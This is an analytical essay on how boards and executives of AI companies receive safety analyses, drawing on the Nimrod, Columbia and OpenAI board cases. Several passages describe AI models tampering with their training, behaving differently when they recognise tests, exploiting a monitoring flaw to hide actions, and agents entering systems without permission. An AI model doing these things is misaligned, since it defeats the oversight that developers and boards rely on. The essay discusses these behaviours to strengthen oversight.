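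The pattern of who read the estimate may apply better to AI companies. Every Democrat on the Intelligence Committee except Edwards recalled reading it, while few senators outside the committee did. Even if some members remember reading more than they did, people seem more likely to read a document when knowing its contents is specifically their job.

### Reports that nobody downloaded

Download counts don't depend on people remembering what they read. In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, Doemeland and Trevino (2014) used them to study 1,611 policy reports that the World Bank, an international development lender, issued between its 2008 and 2012 financial years. The reports were mostly studies of a single country or economic sector. The researchers matched each report's web address with the Bank's records of website traffic.

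Nobody had downloaded 517 of the reports, nearly a third. Almost 40% had between 1 and 100 downloads, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. Of the 1,201 reports the researchers could search for on Google Scholar, 1,054 had no citations.

Some press stories and social media posts concluded that most World Bank reports go unused. The Bank reasonably objected in *Of report downloads and impact* that the governments that commissioned the reports received them directly, and that staff often emailed copies or handed out printed ones. The download count covered only one public database. Newer reports had also had less time to accumulate downloads. Those from 2008 averaged 159, compared with 46 for those from 2012.

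The Bank's own survey of government officials had much more favorable results. It covered 210 projects, and 77% of those who answered a question about the work's effects said it had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions. But officials answered that question for only 113 projects, and the Bank employees who had led the work could choose who received the survey, so the 77% is probably too high. The estimate that nobody read a third of the reports is also probably too high.

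The study's main lesson for AI companies is to avoid measuring the wrong readers. Thousands of people could download a Risk Report without any of the company's directors opening it, and a report that the public ignored could still lead a chief executive who read it to stop a launch. Devex's *World Bank data* (2014) recounts that Bill Gates read the Bank's 1993 World Development Report and then gave $1 billion for vaccinations. This shows how much can depend on a single reader, although the report was one of the Bank's flagship publications, not a specialised country study.

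### When directors let AI do the reading

Directors can now also ask an AI system to summarise long papers. In *Board AI use rises*, Nolen (2026) reports that 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work. In the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* by OnBoard (2026), which makes software for boards, 92% of directors said they used AI for board work, up from 69% a year earlier. The survey found that they mostly used it before meetings, to summarise the papers, research topics and anticipate questions.

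These figures may overstate the practice, since companies that sell board software benefit from the impression that everyone else has already adopted AI. *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*, from the Norwegian business school NHH, found that three in four board members used AI in some form, but that survey has its own bias. NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* acknowledges that the 777 participants volunteered and that 57% of them used AI every day. "Used AI" can also mean anything from drafting an agenda to replacing the reading altogether.

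Directors seem wary of letting AI summaries replace their own reading. In the Irish Examiner's *AI skills vary among Irish business chiefs*, 76% of those surveyed said that the summaries should only supplement their own reading of board papers. But this is an opinion about good practice, and a director with 600 pages to read might sincerely hold it and still read only the summary.

A director who would otherwise have read only five pages of a Risk Report might learn more by questioning an AI system about the other 181 pages. But summarizing the report also creates another point at which its analysis could be softened, after the drafters and executives have already edited it.

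AI companies have an additional problem, because a report may assess the same model that summarises it. In OnBoard's survey, 24% of respondents used Claude. If an Anthropic director used Claude to summarise a Risk Report, Claude's summary would determine which of Claude's faults the director read about. The most likely failure is an ordinary omission. But the August report also considers whether models might quietly undermine safety work, and a director can't rule that out by reading a summary that one of those models wrote. There is no public evidence on whether directors of AI companies use their companies' models to summarise such reports.

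Their companies may not know either. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Deloitte survey were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all. According to *Board Use of AI* (2026), the respondents came from 92 public and 14 private companies and included company secretaries and in-house lawyers, who normally keep the board's records. A company secretary can confirm that a 186-page report reached every director without knowing whether they read it or a few paragraphs from a chatbot.

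## What form of analysis and briefing do leaders use?

AI companies publish some of their long risk analyses, but seldom the summaries, slides and briefing notes that their leaders may rely on instead. Investigators of a military aviation disaster and a spaceflight disaster saw the working documents in those cases and described how the documents failed.

### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, according to *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2009). BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, had drawn it up with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

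Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, later gave a speech to the offshore oil industry, published as the UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*. He said the exercise had produced a great many documents declaring the aircraft safe when it "manifestly was not". The people involved assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the ministry's team had the impression that the job was done.

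In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed common faults in military safety cases. They were too long and obscurely written, the people who operated the equipment had little say in them, and auditors checked only whether staff had followed the process. Many ended up unused, as "shelf-ware". He wanted future safety cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He included "home-grown" because safety cases had routinely been outsourced to industry.

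He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", probably because somebody who has to write a safety case will look for evidence of safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the review.

Inexperience explains some of this, since the armed forces had introduced safety cases only in 2002. But *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, points out that industries that had used safety cases for longer had struggled with them too. AI developers have less experience with safety cases than the armed forces or any of these industries.

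### A warning at the bottom of a slide

In January 2003, shortly after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their results to NASA managers on slides made by Boeing, a contractor. On 1 February, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

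The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines one of those slides. Its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage, but a hurried manager could easily take the title to mean that the damage estimate was cautious. The engineers mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was, on one estimate, 640 times larger than the debris in the data behind their model. That fact should have been the title, because it meant that the model was of very little use for predicting the damage from this impact.

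The Columbia accident investigators concluded that condensing an engineering analysis onto a slide inevitably loses information, and that a slide's layout and wording can misrepresent which points matter most. They were also surprised to keep receiving slides from NASA officials instead of technical reports. Tufte (2003), a specialist in presenting data, drew attention to these findings in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, commenting, "Serious analysis requires serious tools." The investigators had used his study of a slide in their work.

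A better slide might not have saved Columbia's crew, because NASA had seen foam strikes on many earlier flights and had come to tolerate them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticised the silence of the programme's safety staff. It found that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine the effect of the impact, according to findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Managers could have found out if they had wanted to, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

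The crucial doubt appeared in both the Nimrod papers, which were too long, and the Columbia slide, which was too short. This suggests that length is the wrong thing to limit, or at least that a page limit alone will not do much. Accident reports are also biased evidence. They show how a document failed, but investigators rarely study badly written papers that did no harm, and they cannot test whether a better document would have changed the decision.

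### Getting the doubt to the decision-maker

The most common remedy is a short summary that cites a page of the full analysis for every claim. A leader can then look up three or four claims in ten minutes, and the author has to find a basis for each sentence. Page references would have made it easier to learn what "conservatism" meant on the Columbia slide. But they don't prevent omissions. In the invented example earlier, the summary could have accurately cited the page with the 45% success rate for "no threshold crossed", and the chief executive would still not have known that the rate was rising.

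A company could fix this by requiring authors to keep a numbered list of unresolved doubts and account for all of them in the summary, even if most share a single line. For the Nimrod, that line would have read "about 70% of hazards open or unclassified", and readers would have been unlikely to think the work was finished.

Another remedy is to require the people who did the analysis to brief the leaders themselves. Each manager between the evaluator and the chief executive may soften the finding, as the Columbia investigators observed at NASA, and a direct briefing avoids this. Leaders can also ask follow-up questions, such as why the tests stopped at 40 attempts, which the evaluator can answer but a vice-president reading from someone else's slides probably can't.

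Who briefs leaders matters as much as whether they are briefed. John Kerry's briefing on Iraq, for example, came from officials who wanted the war. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 would at least give boards a wider range of sources. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, it asks each company to designate an independent board committee that receives reports from both internal and external evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and receiving a report is a weaker requirement than hearing from its author.

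Briefings have their own problems. Junior staff may hold back when their manager is in the room, and a confident speaker can make thin evidence sound solid. People's memories of what was said will also differ a month later. A company could reduce these problems by giving the evaluators time alone with the directors and keeping the written analysis as the record.

### Making the leader respond

A company can also attach dissent to the report, as Anthropic does with its internal feedback. An objection gives a busy reader a place to start by showing where informed people disagree. But the dissents in the Iraq estimate could not influence senators who never opened it, so objections work better on the first page.

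Attached dissent also depends on people being willing to write it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and they warned that this could discourage others from speaking openly, according to the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Whoever is right, a company that relies on volunteers will hear fewer objections in the months after such a dispute. Assigning someone to write the objections avoids this problem, but the assigned critic may do it half-heartedly.

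A stronger measure is to require a signed judgement before a project can go ahead. Its main advantage is that the project stops if nobody signs, so a leader who has been too busy to look at the analysis holds up the launch instead of letting it through. OpenAI already applies a similar rule to its most serious monitoring alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

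Signatures are easy to give, however. The Nimrod inquiry found that QinetiQ had endorsed BAE Systems' work without reading its reports. A signature under a printed declaration shows only that the signatory had a pen. A sentence in the leader's own words, naming the most serious doubt and explaining why it is acceptable, would be much harder to produce without some understanding. (Signatures that carry personal penalties raise further questions, which a later section takes up.)

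Written replies work in a similar way. The leader must accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons, which makes it awkward to welcome a report and then do nothing. In its response to the Nimrod inquiry, the British government accepted 62 recommendations in full and 18 "in principle", and rejected 4, so anyone could see exactly where it disagreed. Leaders who want to avoid committing usually accept a recommendation "in principle". A prompt, clear reply can still be useless. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that executives answered two employees' emailed warnings by saying that testing had to move quickly.

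The last device is to ask leaders questions that they could answer only if they had followed the argument. Barrett and colleagues have proposed a demanding version, but few chief executives would agree to take an exam. A milder version is to ask each approver, before the vote, what test result would have led them to refuse. Someone who cannot name one has probably not understood the case for approval either. Leaders can get a good answer from an assistant or a chatbot beforehand, so it works best to ask the question in the meeting and have someone who knows the details follow up.

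It also matters whether people question the analysis they are shown. The Nimrod inquiry criticised QinetiQ for not asking any intelligent questions at the meeting where the ministry accepted the safety case. 70% of the hazards were unresolved, so almost any question about them would have sufficed.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning runs combines several of these devices. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only this kind of training, not staff or customer use of models.

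The fullest press account, 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), describes a safety case covering three kinds of protection. The first concerns the training itself. The team must look for flawed exercises that reward a model for cheating, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The second is containment in sandboxes, sealed computing environments that should keep a model from reaching anything outside. Staff must attack the sandboxes repeatedly to find gaps. The third is live monitoring, with an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

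Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer it. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

On paper this is a real change from the advisory role that safety experts had under the April 2025 framework, because the head of safety could stop a run alone. It is unclear whether the chief executive could reverse a veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee could access the safety case but not veto it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power is not concentrated at one level of management. More vetoes would cause more delay but make it harder to get a run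 approved by wearing down one person.

The proposal meets some of Haddon-Cave's criticisms. The company that runs the training would write the safety cases itself. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the content is valid, whereas auditors of military safety cases had checked only the process. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, which makes the safety case unlikely to go unused once it is written. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has described a similar use, in which staff responding to an incident consult the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are still adequate.

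Other criticisms still apply. The assumption of safety may be the hardest to remove, because a team asking to continue a run has already spent a lot of money on it. OpenAI would make a senior leader directly responsible for each safety case and count this in performance reviews. That should help, but the same leader presumably also gets credit for a successful model.

Speed is a related worry. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, left in 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. If staff reporting on a dozen launches felt rushed, a requirement that also covers training runs will add to their load and may tempt them to copy the last safety case and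 change little more than the dates.

Zvi worries about the habit of listing dangers and answering them one by one, because a model may do something that is not on the list. The Nimrod safety case had that kind of gap, and so did OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Someone writing a safety case before that discovery could have relied on the monitoring in good faith and been wrong.

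Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance, raises a more basic difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they never address some of the risks they are responsible for. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to very capable AI. OpenAI concedes part of this, saying that aviation's rigour is hard to match because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

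OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after it published the proposal, so those first runs probably went ahead with less than a full safety case. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process, and it had arranged for outside assessors to complement it. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of these assessors, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It is a good sign that the claims are this specific, because a director can ask what evidence would refute each one.

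### From 150 pages to two

Suppose a company has a 150-page safety case for continuing a training run. It concludes that the run is safe because a monitor would catch a model that tried to tamper with its own training. Staff staged 200 tampering attempts, and the monitor caught 194, or 97%.

That figure would make a fine headline, and it would mislead. Of the 200 attempts, 180 took place in short tasks, where the monitor caught 179. The other 20 were in tasks lasting several hours, and there it caught only 15, or 75%. The next stage of training consists mostly of long tasks, about 60% of the total. If tampering is equally likely in both kinds, the expected rate is:

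0.4 × 99.4% + 0.6 × 75% ≈ 85%

So the monitor would miss about 15% of attempts, five times as many as the headline suggests. With only twenty tests, the true rate for long tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

The full document lists 31 such doubts. The test for including one in the decision paper is whether settling it could change the decision. The table applies this test to five of the 31.

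| Doubt in the full safety case | In the two pages? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor caught only 15 of 20 attempts in long tasks | Yes | Most of the coming run is long tasks |
| In 30 of the 200 tests, the model remarked that it might be in a test | Yes | It may behave differently in real training, which would undermine all the results |
| Engineers tested the sandbox before last week's software update | Yes | The update may have opened a gap, and a retest takes two days |
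| Two graders disagreed about 4% of the answers on a chemistry test | No | The score is far below the threshold on either grader's marks |
| Monitoring may use 18% or 22% of the computing power | No | This affects the budget but not the safety of the run |

The paper opens with the decision and the default: the run stops on Friday unless all three reviewers sign. It then gives the 85% estimate with its range and the three remaining doubts with page references. In one line, the authors state that they judged the other 28 doubts unable to change the decision and cite the page that lists them. The colleague who wrote the dissent report gets a paragraph that the authors cannot edit.

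The second page sets out the company's three choices: continue as planned, continue with short tasks only, or pause for nine days to run 200 more tests on long tasks. The second choice is there only because the paper still included the doubt about long tasks. If the paper had given only the 97% figure, the choice would have been between stopping and going ahead, and the reviewers would very likely have gone ahead. Each reviewer who signs also writes a sentence naming the doubt that worries them most.

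### Do summaries let authors steer leaders?

One objection is that a two-page paper gives its authors enormous influence. They choose which three doubts and which options to include, and in the example they also choose the default. A safety team that wants a delay can make the monitor's failures prominent, while a product team that wants the launch can call the same failures a matter of budget. Leaders who read only the paper won't know what was left out. On this view, they should read the long document or admit that they are deferring to the people who wrote the short one.

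Summaries can steer readers, but so can full reports. Whoever writes the report decides what goes in the introduction and what goes in an appendix, and a director with four hours for all the board's papers will read the introduction. Leaders who receive only 150 pages usually end up with a summary written by an assistant or a chatbot and not checked by anyone who knows the subject. A company can set rules for an official summary. Someone who disagrees with the analysis can read the summary before leaders receive it and object to the choice of doubts it includes, and an internal auditor can compare a few summaries each year with the full reports to see whether the omissions tend to favor one side.

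An error that the authors and the dissenter share is harder to catch. If they all believed that the model could not recognise a test, the 150 pages would not include any doubt about it, and reading them all would not help a leader find the error. Some of the people checking the analysis therefore have to come from outside the team that wrote it.

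## When have boards of AI companies been left uninformed?

The documented cases all come from OpenAI, where several directors concluded that they could not rely on what the chief executive, Sam Altman, told them. The events took place in 2022 and 2023, when a non-profit board controlled the company and had to put its public mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher on that board, later testified that the mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Three directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were also OpenAI executives. When former directors complain that "the board" did not know something, they usually mean the outside directors.

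Much of the evidence became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman kept his directors informed, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business.

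Jurors watched recordings of several depositions, in which lawyers questioned witnesses under oath before the trial. This testimony deserves more weight than interviews, since lying under oath is a crime and both sides can ask questions. But almost every witness had something at stake. Toner and another outside director, Tasha McCauley, had voted to dismiss Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competing start-up, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified.

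*The OpenAI Files*, which two campaign groups published in 2025, is weaker evidence. Fortune (2025) describes it as focused largely on OpenAI's leaders, especially Altman. It gathers earlier reports, so an allegation that appears both there and in a newspaper may come from a single source.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner claimed in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to Fortune (2024). Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that she repeated the claim under oath. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, adds that Toner found out from screenshots and wasn't surprised. Toner had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

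Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, similarly testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The newspaper places this concern before the launch, which would conflict with Toner's account, but the quoted words could equally describe a complaint made afterwards. Zilis is also not a fully independent witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

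Altman could honestly have thought ChatGPT was too minor to mention to the board. It put a chat window on a type of model that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the company called it a research preview. If so, he alone decided what was important enough for the directors to know, and he was badly wrong about ChatGPT.

Toner's complaint is that the board was not told about the launch of ChatGPT. She does not claim that anyone withheld a written warning about the product from her. The case shows that directors could be unaware of a major release, which is less serious than concealing a known danger. Still, they could hardly have asked about the dangers of a product they had never heard of.

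OpenAI replied in 2024 through Bret Taylor, who became chair after the events of November 2023. He said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and cited an outside review of Altman's dismissal. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, which reproduces the interview and the reply, notes that Taylor did not address her specific claims.

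### Safety approvals for GPT-4

OpenAI had an internal group, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), that reviewed new models before release. OpenAI ran it jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. The DSB was not part of OpenAI's board of directors.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model. It reports that Toner later learned the DSB had approved only one. This account is not sworn testimony, but it is consistent with Toner's statement in the podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

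If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case of the directors receiving wrong information about safety. They needed to know only how many of three approvals existed, which required no technical judgement. Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered, but a director could reasonably expect a chief executive to check before answering.

The same article reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. It is unclear when Altman himself found out, which matters because Microsoft ran the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him.

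The trial did little to clarify the test in India. McCauley's testimony touched on it, but at least one press account of her testimony confuses the test with a later dispute over a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. The safest conclusion is that the former directors regarded the test as a breach of procedure that they should have heard about. None of these accounts describes the test as having harmed anyone.

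The directors were struggling to get a correct list of approvals, and even with one they would have learned little about GPT-4's dangers. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. An approval from the DSB showed that a review had taken place, but it was only modest evidence that the model was safe.

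### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, began with a conversation between Altman and Murati. Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the DSB. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

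Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told the directors about this in a memo, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about that passage in October 2025, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Sutskever said that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

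McCauley also testified that Altman had misstated the lawyers' view, but she probably learned of this from Murati or the memo. If so, Murati is the only one of the three witnesses with direct knowledge of the conversation. Her testimony is still good evidence that Altman told her something untrue, because she was there and checked what he said.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also alleged that OpenAI released the model without a review, but the testimony is weaker evidence for this claim. Molo asked an expert witness, Schizer, to assume that it was true and that Altman had falsely told others no review was required. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That seems right as a principle, but Schizer was not testifying about what had happened.

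In his reported answers at the trial, Altman spoke about his honesty in general and did not explain what he told Murati about the lawyers. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to DW. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", though according to Daily Journal he admitted to having told the occasional lie.

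### The documents that reached the directors

In October 2023, two executives began telling the outside directors that they could not trust Altman. Toner recalled in her interview that they spoke of "psychological abuse", said he was the wrong person to lead the company, and sent screenshots to support their complaints. She added that they had since tried to play down what they said.

Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he wrote a 52-page memo for the directors, which accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". One of the outside directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him whether he had screenshots. Sutskever believed the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions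 with the directors "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, the company's president.

As far as the questioning shows, most of the memo concerned management, and the main exception was the passage on the DSB. Sutskever accused Altman of setting executives against one another, retaliating against Murati for her feedback, and behaving similarly in an earlier job. The memo was directly relevant to whether the directors could trust the person who told them about risk, though it was not a risk analysis.

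The document was also long, at 52 pages, but the directors had requested and received it, and apparently used it to reach a decision within weeks. Few of the senators who voted on the Iraq war had read an assessment that was less than twice as long. The directors were probably more willing to read theirs because they had a specific question.

They had less reason to be confident in the answer. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" her. He didn't check a claim about Brockman's previous job with Brockman, or speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings he described. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had spoken to none of the people named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

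In the memo, Sutskever suggested other people the directors might want to talk to. He did not know whether the directors had done so and did not recall discussing it with them. He now believes that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever also wanted a particular outcome. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His memo left out doubts about the evidence against Altman, much as doubts about a model were lost on the way to the chief executive in the invented example earlier. Directors can receive a distorted account from a critic of management as well as from management.

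### Altman's dismissal and return

Directors Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. According to Lopatto, Altman testified that they would not explain the decision beyond telling him that he had not been consistently candid. The directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers in advance. Toner said they expected Altman to "pull out all the stops" to prevent the dismissal if he learned of it.

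The directors' secrecy worked, but it left them with few allies. Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence in the memo. Yet she testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. One argument for her view is that a charity founded to make AI safe might do more good by closing than by building something dangerous. But her reply was a poor way to win over people who were about to lose their jobs, and Sutskever disagreed with her about the company's situation at that point.

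Over 95% of employees asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to Taylor. Microsoft had also offered Altman a job, so staff could follow him there. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, the directors agreed to take him back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

Taylor treats the employees' support as evidence in Altman's favour, and it probably is to some extent, since people who worked with him wanted him back. But Toner gives other reasons for it. She said staff heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. Some stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale, while others cared about their work and colleagues. People who'd had bad experiences with Altman were also afraid to oppose him in case he returned. Employees could have had any of these reasons without knowing whether he had misled the board, and most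 of them could not have known.

OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. But he was their "main conduit to the company", as Toner put it, so they had little independent information to judge him by. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors also could not make employees work for a new chief executive or Microsoft support one.

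The directors believed that questioning more people would alert Altman, so they checked little of what Murati and Sutskever had given them. As a result, they had few verified examples to show staff, who heard a vague accusation from the board and a very specific warning from the executives about the company's collapse.

### What the outside review found

OpenAI's new board set up a special committee to examine Sam Altman's dismissal, and the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders know the findings only from the company's own account.

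According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the former board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond to their concerns, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review found they had acted in good faith. The special committee recommended keeping Altman, and he rejoined the board.

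OpenAI relies most on the review's finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding is compatible with Toner's account. She claims that the directors could not trust the information Altman gave them, including what he said about safety procedures, not that they dismissed him because they thought a particular model was dangerous. The review attributes the dismissal to a "loss of trust", which is close to her explanation.

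The lawyers who conducted the review had 30,000 documents and may well have found out how many GPT-4 enhancements the DSB had approved and when Altman learned of the Indian test. The published summary addresses neither question. It confirms that the former board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons, which shows that the directors were honest about why they acted. The public has only the testimony and press accounts to judge whether those reasons were correct.

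The new board announced several changes at the same time, including stricter rules on conflicts of interest, an anonymous hotline for staff and more board committees. It later created the Safety and Security Committee. Both the hotline and the committee let directors hear about safety without going through the chief executive, which suggests the new board saw some weakness in the old arrangement even though it backed Altman.

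### Did the directors act rightly?

The more critical view is that the directors ruined a defensible decision by failing to explain it. They accused a popular chief executive of dishonesty without giving examples, even to the woman they had chosen to replace him. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, testified that the process was "rushed" and that the board was inexperienced. A few interviews with the people named in the memo could have exposed its weaker claims and strengthened the others.

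Defenders reply that the directors had little choice. A board that needs proof before it dismisses a chief executive will often have to get that proof from him or from people who report to him. Toner acknowledged that Altman could find an innocent explanation for any single incident, but said that after years of such incidents the directors no longer believed him. On this view, the directors could dismiss him because they could no longer rely on what he told them and could not do their job without reliable information, even if they could not prove that he had lied about GPT-4 Turbo.

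The defence is persuasive about the directors' decision but much less persuasive about how they carried it out. They had reasons to distrust Altman that did not depend on Murati's screenshots. They knew about the ChatGPT launch from their own experience, and Toner had learned that two of the three GPT-4 approvals did not exist. They had also been surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

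The three approvals would have been the best example to give staff. Any employee could have understood it, and the DSB's records could have confirmed or refuted it within a day. Publishing it might have carried legal risks, and the directors may have wanted to protect their sources. It might not have saved the directors, given the money at stake and the loyalty to Altman. But it would have forced a discussion of whether the board had received accurate information. Instead, for four days, most of the discussion was about whether the company would survive.

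The directors could also have hired a law firm before dismissing Altman, instead of leaving that to their successors. Altman might have found out about a quiet inquiry, and a review as long as WilmerHale's would almost certainly have leaked. A shorter review, limited to what he had told the board about safety approvals, might have been possible.

### Other companies

No comparable case appears to be documented at Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that their directors are better informed, because more is publicly known about OpenAI's board than about theirs. OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive and failed, two of the directors later spoke about it in public, and a lawsuit made thousands of pages of evidence public. If a director of another AI company learned about a model from social media, the public would probably never hear of it.

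Some of these companies are also less likely to have a crisis that produces evidence. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who distrusted him could not realistically remove him and would have less reason to collect documents. The directors of Google's parent company oversee a much larger business and may see a model launch as a routine matter for management.

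The trial produced one comparison with xAI. OpenAI's lawyers got a witness named Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reports. The comparison concerns safety work in general and doesn't show what xAI's directors know.

Anthropic has made more specific promises about informing its board, but they do not cover models released between Risk Reports, so a surprise like ChatGPT would still be possible. Anthropic's directors probably hear about major launches beforehand, but the company could fail to tell them without breaking its published policy.

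## When has a safety finding changed what a company did?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times stopped training, restricted a model or kept one from the public, and gave safety as the reason. Usually they did so only after an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) had entered a computer system without permission. The best examples of a company acting on its own tests are OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and its decision not to release the next version.

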